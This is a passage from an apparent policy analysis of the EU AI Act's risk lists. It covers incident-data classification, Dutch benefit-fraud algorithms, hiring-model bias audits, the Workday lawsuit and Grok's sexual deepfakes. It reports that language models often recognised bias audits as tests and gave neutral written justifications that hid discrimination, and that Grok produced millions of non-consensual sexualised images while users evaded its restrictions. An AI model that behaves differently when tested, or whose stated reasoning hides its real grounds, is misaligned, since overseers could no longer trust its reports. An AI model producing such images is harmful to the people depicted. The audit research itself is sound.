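This gives the list some support, since many of the harms that reached the news in areas such as policing and employment came from uses lawmakers had anticipated. But the method could reveal only certain kinds of omission. None of the six groups was for harm caused by minimal-risk systems, although such harm would have been the most direct sign that the Act's boundaries were in the wrong place. A harmful use outside the eight areas could at most become a candidate for a ban.

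The Commission also gave no incident count for any individual use, so we can't tell whether listed uses cause more harm than unlisted ones, or whether some listed uses have no incidents. None of its examples comes from critical infrastructure, for which it had no indication of harm in 2021 either. Because these are only examples, the absence is at most weak evidence that critical infrastructure has had no incidents.

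### Other attempts to sort incidents by tier

Researchers have sorted a different collection, the AI Incident Database, into the Act's tiers. Since the database started in 2020, members of the public have submitted news reports, which editors review and group by event. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify every incident in the database. The Repository has since published an updated version with noticeably different results.

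| Classification | Prohibited | High-risk | Outside the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2026 | About 20%, including similar practices | About 20%, half of it under product rules | Almost half, including incidents covered by other laws |
| MIT tracker, older version | 3% | 35% | Not an option |
| MIT tracker, current version | 5% | 26% | Not an option |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of groups. The tool that Mylius built for the tracker assigns each incident to one of the Act's four tiers (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). Incidents involving a copyright dispute or a military drone naturally fall into the minimal-risk tier, which Gasiola and colleagues describe as a residual category. The Commission removed such incidents first. Leaving the Commission's first group out of the total raises its two 20% shares to about 40% each.

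The two studies also defined prohibited practices differently. The Commission's 20% includes scams and sexual deepfakes that it was only considering for a ban, while the tracker's 3% or 5% is an estimate of what the Act already prohibits.

The high-risk share fell from 35% to 26% between the two versions of the tracker, although both use the same database and the same tiers. The company Arcola AI now runs the classification, and the database has grown. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reported incidents. Most deepfakes fall under the transparency duties, so a growing number of them would lower the high-risk share even if hiring software and police systems caused as much harm as before. It isn't clear how much of the nine-point fall comes from the new incidents and how much from the new classifier.

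A much larger dataset shows how uncertain the labels can be. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 reports, mostly from Chinese and English-language news, into 54,386 incidents. Experts reviewed and corrected the labels on 2,285 incidents. The researchers trained a language model on most of these and tested it on the rest, where it picked the right tier 54% of the time. They then used the model to label the whole dataset.

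Errors at this rate can badly distort the totals. If 10% of incidents are really high-risk, and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong tiers, it would correctly label 54% of the high-risk incidents, or 5.4% of all incidents. It would also wrongly label about 15% of the others as high-risk, adding 13.8% of all incidents. The apparent high-risk share would be about 19%, almost twice the true one. Zhang and colleagues recommend the labels for studying broad patterns rather than judging individual cases, but systematic errors don't cancel out in the totals.

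Language models classify systems far more accurately when the input states what the system is for. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), the model received a description of each system's role, domain, type, input data and intended use. It scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, on a scale where 1 means no errors. It was less reliable at separating the transparency tier from minimal risk. The benchmark's scenarios are clearer than news stories, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the Commission's. But the difference fits the Commission's complaint about short summaries. The Act classifies systems by intended purpose, which a journalist describing an accident has little reason to mention.

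### What counts as one incident

Anyone comparing categories must first decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as a single incident or as one for each family. A single entry would give it the same weight as a chatbot's rude reply, but an entry for each family would let one failure dominate the database.

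Software that groups news reports can split one incident into several groups or merge separate incidents into one. In a test of RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues' method produced 476 groups from reports about 351 real incidents. When they tried a looser rule, it merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

The OECD monitor tends to record one event as several incidents. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after an injury can therefore add a second incident. For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem,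 three individual cases remained.

That example is extreme because these cases led to lawsuits and a lot of commentary, so the Commission's 3,791 entries shouldn't be divided by 25. But duplication is probably worst for the harms that interest journalists most, so it changes the groups' shares as well as the total.

### Which harms reach the news

News coverage also affects trends in reported incidents. Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME, which attributes part of the increase to greater media attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, suggests that this effect may be outweighed by under-reporting, because each failure becomes less newsworthy as AI systems become routine. If so, a harm could become more common while the number of reports stays flat.

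Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage has grown, while others have declined or come and gone. The AI Incident Database's editors (2026) acknowledge that deepfake scams are common in their records partly because the press covers them heavily.

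The choice of sources affects the results at least as much. In the older MIT tracker, 329 incidents involved fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, about 27% of the total. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same list of risk types for RiskNet, which includes a large body of Chinese news, and found a share of about 12%. A regulator relying on the MIT tracker would see fraud as the main problem, but would rank it third using RiskNet.

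Companies hold logs and complaints that could correct some of these biases, but they rarely volunteer them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases also lack activity logs and system details, so an outsider often can't tell whether the model, its settings or its user was at fault.

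### Counts without denominators

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't measure risk, because risk depends on how often people use a system. The study of chatbots and self-harm in the *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates both quantities for the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
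| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged this or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad conversations rose by about two thirds, but their share of all conversations fell by almost half. Whether the problem got better or worse depends on whether a regulator cares about total harm or product safety. The researchers based these estimates largely on OpenAI's own figures and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. Allowing for that uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both had grown, and a 32% probability that the trends were too weak to classify.

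The same problem affects any attempt to judge the high-risk list by the Commission's results, because the same incident data could count for or against the list depending on what share of AI systems is high-risk. About 20% of the incidents fell under the product rules or in Annex III areas. If high-risk systems make up 5% of all AI systems, the lower end of the Commission's 2021 forecast, they would have nearly five times as many incidents per system as the rest. If they make up 15%, the upper end, the ratio is 1.4. If they make up 25%, which the appliedAI study of 106 business systems couldn't rule out, they would have fewer incidents per system than the rest.

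### Harms that leave no incident

In 2024 the AI Incident Database contained two cases that matched the self-harm study's definition, both suicides, while an estimated 2.4 million conversations went wrong. Most of those conversations presumably didn't end in injury, but a regulator would have learned almost nothing from the database about how chatbots treat people in distress.

Discrimination is harder still to record. Rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected, so discrimination usually becomes public only when someone with data or legal powers investigates. Children also depend on others to report what happened to them. All 1,331 cases in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* were recorded through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes the child's own account.

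This affects how much weight a lack of incidents should carry. Let d be the chance that a harmful use would have produced at least one report during the period, and suppose that a harmless use produces none. If no report appears, the odds that the use is harmful shrink by a factor of 1 − d. Take a regulator who starts out thinking that a use is as likely to be harmful as not:

| Chance that harm would have been reported (d) | Probability that the use is harmful, after no reports |
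|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 49% |

The value of d is high for a self-driving taxi that hits pedestrians, so a clean record is reassuring, but it is probably low for learning software that quietly steers some pupils towards easier material. The Commission's finding of no incidents involving self-taught learning systems is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. Its conclusion that they don't belong on the list may still be right on grounds of severity, since a pupil can usually stop using such a system and it doesn't decide who gets a school place.

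A few well-documented cases are still enough to show that a type of harm is real and that no current rule clearly covers it. The Commission used the data on sexual deepfakes this way, and this was its most convincing use of the data.

### Rules that hadn't started

The incidents can't show whether the Act works. Thirteen of the seventeen months came before the first bans applied, and the other four came before anyone could enforce them. Many of the incidents also happened outside Europe, where the Act may have no effect. The European Commission's statement that it expected the product rules to mitigate about a tenth of the incidents is therefore a prediction.

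The data could serve as a baseline for later reviews, but only if the OECD keeps the monitor's counting method the same, and it had already changed that method once during the period. The data were also almost a year old when the Commission adopted its report. The Commission's next assessment was due in 2026, too early to draw on any experience of the high-risk duties.

The data should improve once providers and users of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports, and that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the evidence for the Commission's lists, even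 if it becomes much stronger.

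## Benefit-fraud scoring and hiring tools: two listed uses compared

Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A score that determines whose payments officials investigate and reclaim seems to fit this wording, although the annex doesn't mention fraud detection. The annex also covers hiring software. The evidence on benefits comes largely from court rulings and official inquiries, most of them Dutch. The evidence on hiring comes mainly from experiments with invented applicants, plus an undecided American lawsuit.

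### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013 it began using a risk model that gave each application a score between 0 and 1, based on details about the applicant, including whether they were a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of what had raised a score.

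The worst harm to parents came after selection, when officials could stop the allowance and demand years of paperwork. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance. In an invented example, a parent received €12,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share. The authority's practice was to reclaim all €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed a small part of it. The authority also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary repayment plan. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and offers each of them at least €30,000.

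Three official bodies established the main facts:

- In October 2019 the highest administrative court, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead.
- In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including as an indicator in the risk model. It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.
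- In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned a month later.

These findings establish the harm and the discrimination, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the model contributed to either. The compensation scheme covers benefit years from 2005, eight years before the model existed. Officials also selected families without using the model. In 2014, for example, an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. None of the three findings gives the share of victims whom the model had selected.

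The all-or-nothing rule probably accounts for most of the severity of the harm. Without it, a parent with a high score would have faced an intrusive check and perhaps a modest bill. Officials applying the rule without the model would still have ruined families over small errors, although they might have picked different families. The model helped determine who suffered under the rule, and it made non-citizens more likely to be among them.

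Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems concern the system itself. Better data and an explanation for each score could have reduced the discrimination, but they wouldn't have changed the repayment rule. The fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies must complete before using such a system, comes closest to addressing that rule. An honest assessment would have had to consider what happened to people after the model selected them.

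### SyRI, Rotterdam and the British checks

System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined government records to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud in chosen neighbourhoods. A 2014 law allowed it to draw on 17 categories of data, including debts, housing and education. It produced a list of people whom officials might investigate. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

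The court objected mainly that the government had not disclosed the risk model, so neither residents nor judges could check how it worked. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, since authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, but it didn't find that the system had wrongly accused anyone. The ruling is therefore strong evidence that SyRI violated rights, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the scores were accurate.

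Much more is known about how Rotterdam's model worked. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. Developers had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, without separating deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. People with high scores could face an interrogation about their finances and private lives. The city suspended the model in 2021, the year its audit office warned about bias.

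Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and its training data. By changing one characteristic at a time, they found that being a woman, being a parent, being young or speaking Dutch poorly raised a person's score. This is good evidence of how the model scored people, and better than any available for SyRI. It doesn't show how many blameless people the city investigated because of the model, or how many it would have investigated anyway.

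Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to select housing-benefit claims for review. According to official figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024, about two thirds of the claims selected over three years were correct, so more than 200,000 people were reviewed unnecessarily. In a pilot, 64% of selected claims had contained an error, but in regular use the rate was 34–37% a year.

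A one-in-three hit rate isn't necessarily bad, since random checks might find errors even less often. The harm to most of these claimants was far smaller than in the Dutch childcare cases, because an unnecessary review is unpleasant but seldom ruinous. The fall from 64% is more worrying, because it suggests that a pilot can be a poor guide to performance in regular use.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

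Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to identify welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city limited it to 15 characteristics, left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a method that let caseworkers see what contributed to each score. It also hired outside consultants to test for bias and consulted a council of benefit recipients, who opposed the project.

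The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In their tests, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality was not an input. Other characteristics can stand in for nationality. The developers then gave some training examples more weight, which largely removed the difference in the test data.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project that November, as Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025.

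A pilot longer than three months might have given a different result. But the city had taken most of the precautions that the AI Act requires, and the model still wasn't fair. The precautions did let the city measure the problem, which gave it a reason to stop before it relied on the model. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for the high-risk duties, although it supports testing on real cases more than it supports assessments on paper.

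### Whether these systems were AI

The Act applies only to systems that "infer" how to produce their outputs. This excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but it is unclear whether simple statistical scores are covered.

| Selection method | How it worked | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare risk model | Learned from earlier cases | Probably |
| Childcare group investigations | Officials' suspicions | No |
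| SyRI | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Rotterdam's model | Hundreds of decision trees, trained on past investigations | Yes |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Explainable machine-learning model | Yes |

The best-documented harm in the table is from the childcare cases, and it came partly from people and rules that the Act doesn't cover. Rotterdam and Amsterdam are the clearest examples of AI, but the evidence there is more about biased scores than proven injuries.

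The definition of AI also matters for future systems. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, a decades-old method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of facts. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) considers the wording unclear, because developers also commonly use logistic regression for machine learning. One company that sells employment software told the agency that the definition might push others to say they had only "regression tools", even though such tools could do just as much damage.

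FRA wants authorities to read the definition broadly. The Dutch record supports this, because a simple score combined with a harsh rule can hurt people badly. The record also suggests that a law about AI is only a partial remedy, since officials could do the same harm with a spreadsheet or without any score.

### Audits of hiring models

In a hiring audit, researchers submit matching applications under different names and compare the decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level American jobs. The two applications in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models.

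In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the task more realistic by adding details such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured a different decision by having five models, including the old GPT-3.5, estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Each CV came in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups.

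| Audit | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, one model from 2023 | Phone interview | White names ahead by 2.1 percentage points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, 13 later models | Phone interview | Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4–3.0 points; four had no clear gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Shortlisting | Black names behind by 0.2 points, within the margin of error |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview | Black and female candidates ahead, by up to 12 points |
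| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | 1.0–2.8% higher for men |

The fear behind the listing was that software would copy employers' past prejudice. Only GPT-3.5, the 2023 model, clearly did so in the interview decisions. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training to make models behave well first overcorrected and then moved some of them towards neutrality. That's plausible, but they didn't test it, and one old model is weak evidence for a claim about a whole generation. Two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names are also no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models at once.

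Not every result fits the reversal. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs, giving women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In Keita and colleagues' own results, the salary gap favoured men in all five models, including one from DeepSeek. But a DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points. A system can apparently favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another.

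Part of the salary gap came from wording. The women's versions used words such as "empathetic", while the men's used words such as "decisive". Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same wording for both genders. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the models acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts.

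Vohra and Ravikiran's finding of no bias also has limits. Their audit used only 12 basic CVs for hiring, under 40 pairs of names, so the result may not extend to other jobs. Models also often identify an audit as a test. When they were shown one application under several names and later asked an open question about the request's purpose, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore hid their ranking comparisons among applications of varying quality, where models gave that description only 2% of the time. In these rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference did, although the estimates were too uncertain to separate the two effects.

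Karvonen and Marks found large gaps even though they had told the models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications, so an employer reading it wouldn't have noticed the discrimination. When a CV omitted the applicant's name, listing a historically Black college was enough to affect decisions. The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by altering the models' internal representations of race and gender, but most employers can't do this with software they rent.

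These audits establish that changing the identity on a CV can change a language model's decision about it, sometimes by a lot. But none tested a product that an employer had bought and set up, or involved real applicants, so they don't establish which group European hiring software disadvantages today or how many people have lost a job because of it.

### Comparison with human recruiters

Human discrimination in hiring is far better documented. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. In the largest recent American experiment, economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

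Gao and colleagues compare their models with a figure of 1.6 points from the same experiment, adjusted for employer and occupation, and conclude that GPT-3.5 was more biased than the human recruiters. Compared with the unadjusted figure of 2.1 points, it was about equally biased. Most of the later models had smaller gaps than the humans, usually in the other direction. But a gap in percentage points also depends on the share of applicants who get a positive answer, which may have differed between the models and the companies.

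People also discriminate more in some hiring processes than in others. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), the callback rate for applicants other than White men was 1.6 percentage points lower than for White men in occupations where job adverts seldom mentioned objective screening, such as tests. There was no gap in occupations where adverts often mentioned it. The difference between the two groups of occupations becomes uncertain under a stricter statistical check, and the jobs may differ in other ways. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that replacing a recruiter's impression with a structured assessment always makes discrimination worse.

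*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) is the only one of these studies that compares people and software on a working recruitment platform. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there see a list of candidates recommended by software, which they can use or skip before searching a database of CVs themselves. The researchers calculated how likely a woman's CV was to be selected compared with a man's, expressed as a ratio where 1 means equal chances.

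| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at them | 0.85 |

Recruiters and software together did slightly better than recruiters alone, and the software alone did worst. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from differences between the jobs. A fairer comparison uses only the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations. For those jobs, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 and the final selection had a ratio of 0.85.

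Kaya and Bogers compared the candidates with everyone in the database, not only with people qualified for the job. If more of the vacancies were in male-dominated trades, the ratio would fall below 1 without any discrimination. But the mix of vacancies can't easily explain why recruiters and software differed on the same jobs, so the software probably did favour men more than the recruiters did. The study is the strongest evidence here that a real hiring system can disadvantage women, but it measures who received a message, not who got a job.

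### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal test of hiring tools is a lawsuit against Workday, an American company whose recruitment software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none, and that some rejections arrived within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which he argues could have revealed his race.

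The judge rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). She let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explained at the time that Workday would be able to present evidence later.

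More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to deny that request and break up the existing group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the people who joined. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

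Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software discriminated. Measuring the software's effect would require rejection rates by age or race for everyone who applied.

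The hearing on 9 March 2027 will decide who can sue together, not whether Workday discriminated, so the case is evidence of a serious allegation. News databases can make an allegation look like a finding. OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that a judge "largely upheld claims that the AI system violated anti-discrimination laws". In fact, the judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday had to face the claims.

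### What providers and users know about their own systems

Companies and public authorities might have better evidence than outsiders. For its 2025 study, FRA conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden with experts and with people who develop or use potentially high-risk systems. The systems covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits.

None of the developers or users interviewed had a structured way of assessing risks to fundamental rights. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. None of those working in the employment field mentioned the right to choose an occupation. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The sample was small. The interviews also took place before the high-risk duties applied, so some of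 these organisations may have improved since. But unpublished company assessments are unlikely to contain the missing evidence of harm or safety.

Many interviewees relied on human oversight as a safeguard, but FRA warns that people may trust a system's output too much. The Danish and Dutch cases suggest when oversight works. Jobindex's recruiters could ignore the recommendations and search for other candidates, and their final selections were more balanced. The Dutch officials received a high score without an explanation and worked in an organisation that already suspected the parents of fraud. Both cases would have met a requirement that a person review the output.

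### How well each listing holds up

The benefits listing rests on serious rights violations that courts and official inquiries confirmed. The victims depended on the payments and had little power to object. The evidence that AI caused the harm is weaker, because the worst injuries came from a repayment rule that needed no AI. Rotterdam's biased scores and Amsterdam's failed correction partly address this weakness, since they are direct evidence of what such models do. Most of the evidence is also Dutch, and a similar model might do much less harm in a country with gentler rules.

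The case for listing hiring tools rests mainly on experiments and on an analogy with human prejudice. The analogy has weakened since 2021, because many newer language models favour the groups that human recruiters tend to reject. The listing can still be justified, because rejecting a White man over his name is also discrimination, and the Danish data suggest that older forms of bias persist in at least one working system. But lawmakers can't assume they know whom the software harms, or that a human recruiter would have been fairer.

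Better evidence on hiring will require data that many companies avoid collecting. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't consider it. Kaya and Bogers later had to infer gender from first names. The Workday data contain no ages. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process some sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. If developers do so, later reviews of Annex III could compare real rejection rates instead of relying on invented CVs.

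## Sexual deepfakes, companion chatbots and scams

Benefit scoring and hiring software are in Annex III because providers sell them for purposes it lists. Image generators, general chatbots and voice-cloning tools are usually not sold for those purposes, but they feature in some of the most often reported AI harms. EU lawmakers have banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission is monitoring companion and therapy chatbots, and an older ban covers only some scams.

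### How a harmful system can stay off the list

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a general chatbot typically describes it as an assistant for writing, coding and answering questions, none of which is an Annex III use. The chatbot's classification doesn't change no matter how many teenagers tell it about suicidal thoughts.

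The Act deals with foreseeable misuse mostly after a system has been classified as high-risk. The provider must then assess how people might misuse it. The high-risk rules don't require this for other systems, so under those rules a company has to study the misuse of a general tool only if the tool is high-risk for some other reason.

A system's classification can change when a business repurposes it. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants gives it a purpose listed as high-risk and takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider must then help the employer comply, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But someone who confides in a chatbot hasn't legally repurposed it, and the Act's duties for users don't apply to personal, non-professional activity.

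It makes sense to classify systems by intended purpose, because almost any general tool can do harm in some conceivable use, and a list based on possible uses would cover nearly all of them. But a list based on intended purpose will miss harms that come from ordinary use of a general tool, even when the evidence of harm is strong.

The transparency duties apply to many of these systems, but labelling a fake nude does not stop it from humiliating the woman in it.

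### The Grok images

Sexual deepfakes were common long before Grok. One of the largest forums for them, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But people had to seek out such a site or a "nudification" app, which edits photos to make people look naked.

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. Users of X, the social network that xAI owns, could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would publicly post the altered picture. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous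 nine.

Not all of these images were sexual. The journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of them, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and used a statistical model to estimate the total. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, analysed another set of more than 20,000.

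| Estimate by | What it counted | Share of images | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% | 3 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of children | About 0.5% | 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | – |

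These estimates are more consistent than they first appear. AI Forensics classed 81% of the people in minimal clothing as women, so about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the journalists' 41%. The Center's share is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted swimwear, underwear and sexual poses as "sexualised", so its figure covers much more than nudity.

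The figure for children is the least certain. It comes from 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone means the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds more error. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, but it used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and included images that weren't sexualised.

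The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* gives a much lower figure of at least 6,700 sexual images for 5 and 6 January together. That can't be right if Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, as the journalists' total implies. Bloomberg had reported 6,700 an hour for the same dates, which fits the other estimates, so someone probably dropped the words "an hour".

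Ordinary X users asked for most of these pictures. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users coached one another on how to word the requests. But unlike a maker of photo-editing software, xAI generated each image with its own software and published it from the software's account.

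On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it said that nobody could prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics found that users could still get around them.

All this may count as one incident in the monitor that the Commission used for its review. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single AI-written entry covering about 3 million images. It describes all of them as non-consensual, although the Center had measured whether they were sexualised, not whether the people shown had consented. Most probably hadn't, but the estimate doesn't establish how many.

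### Why the existing bans didn't apply

Two of the original bans in Article 5 looked as if they might cover sexual deepfakes. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers those that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

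The European Commission concluded in its 2026 review that neither Article 5(1)(a) nor (b) of the AI Act applied to sexual deepfakes, because image generators don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Both provisions concern a system's effect on a person's decisions, whereas a woman shown in a Grok deepfake is harmed by what the system produced for somebody else and may never have used it herself.

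That gap had been in the law since 2024, and the Commission could have found it before Grok. Its incident data ended in May 2025 and already contained many sexual deepfakes. Several respondents to its consultation that summer had also raised them. But the Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for the review, and its Digital Omnibus proposal in November didn't include a ban.

### Who got the ban into the law

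Calls for a ban began within weeks of the Grok images. On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to ban AI nudity apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Spain made its own proposal the same month because of the Grok controversy, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), a Spanish government statement.

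The Commission was slower to accept that the Act needed changing. European Newsroom reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament the existing bans could be relevant. The Commission meanwhile opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires X to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of its services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

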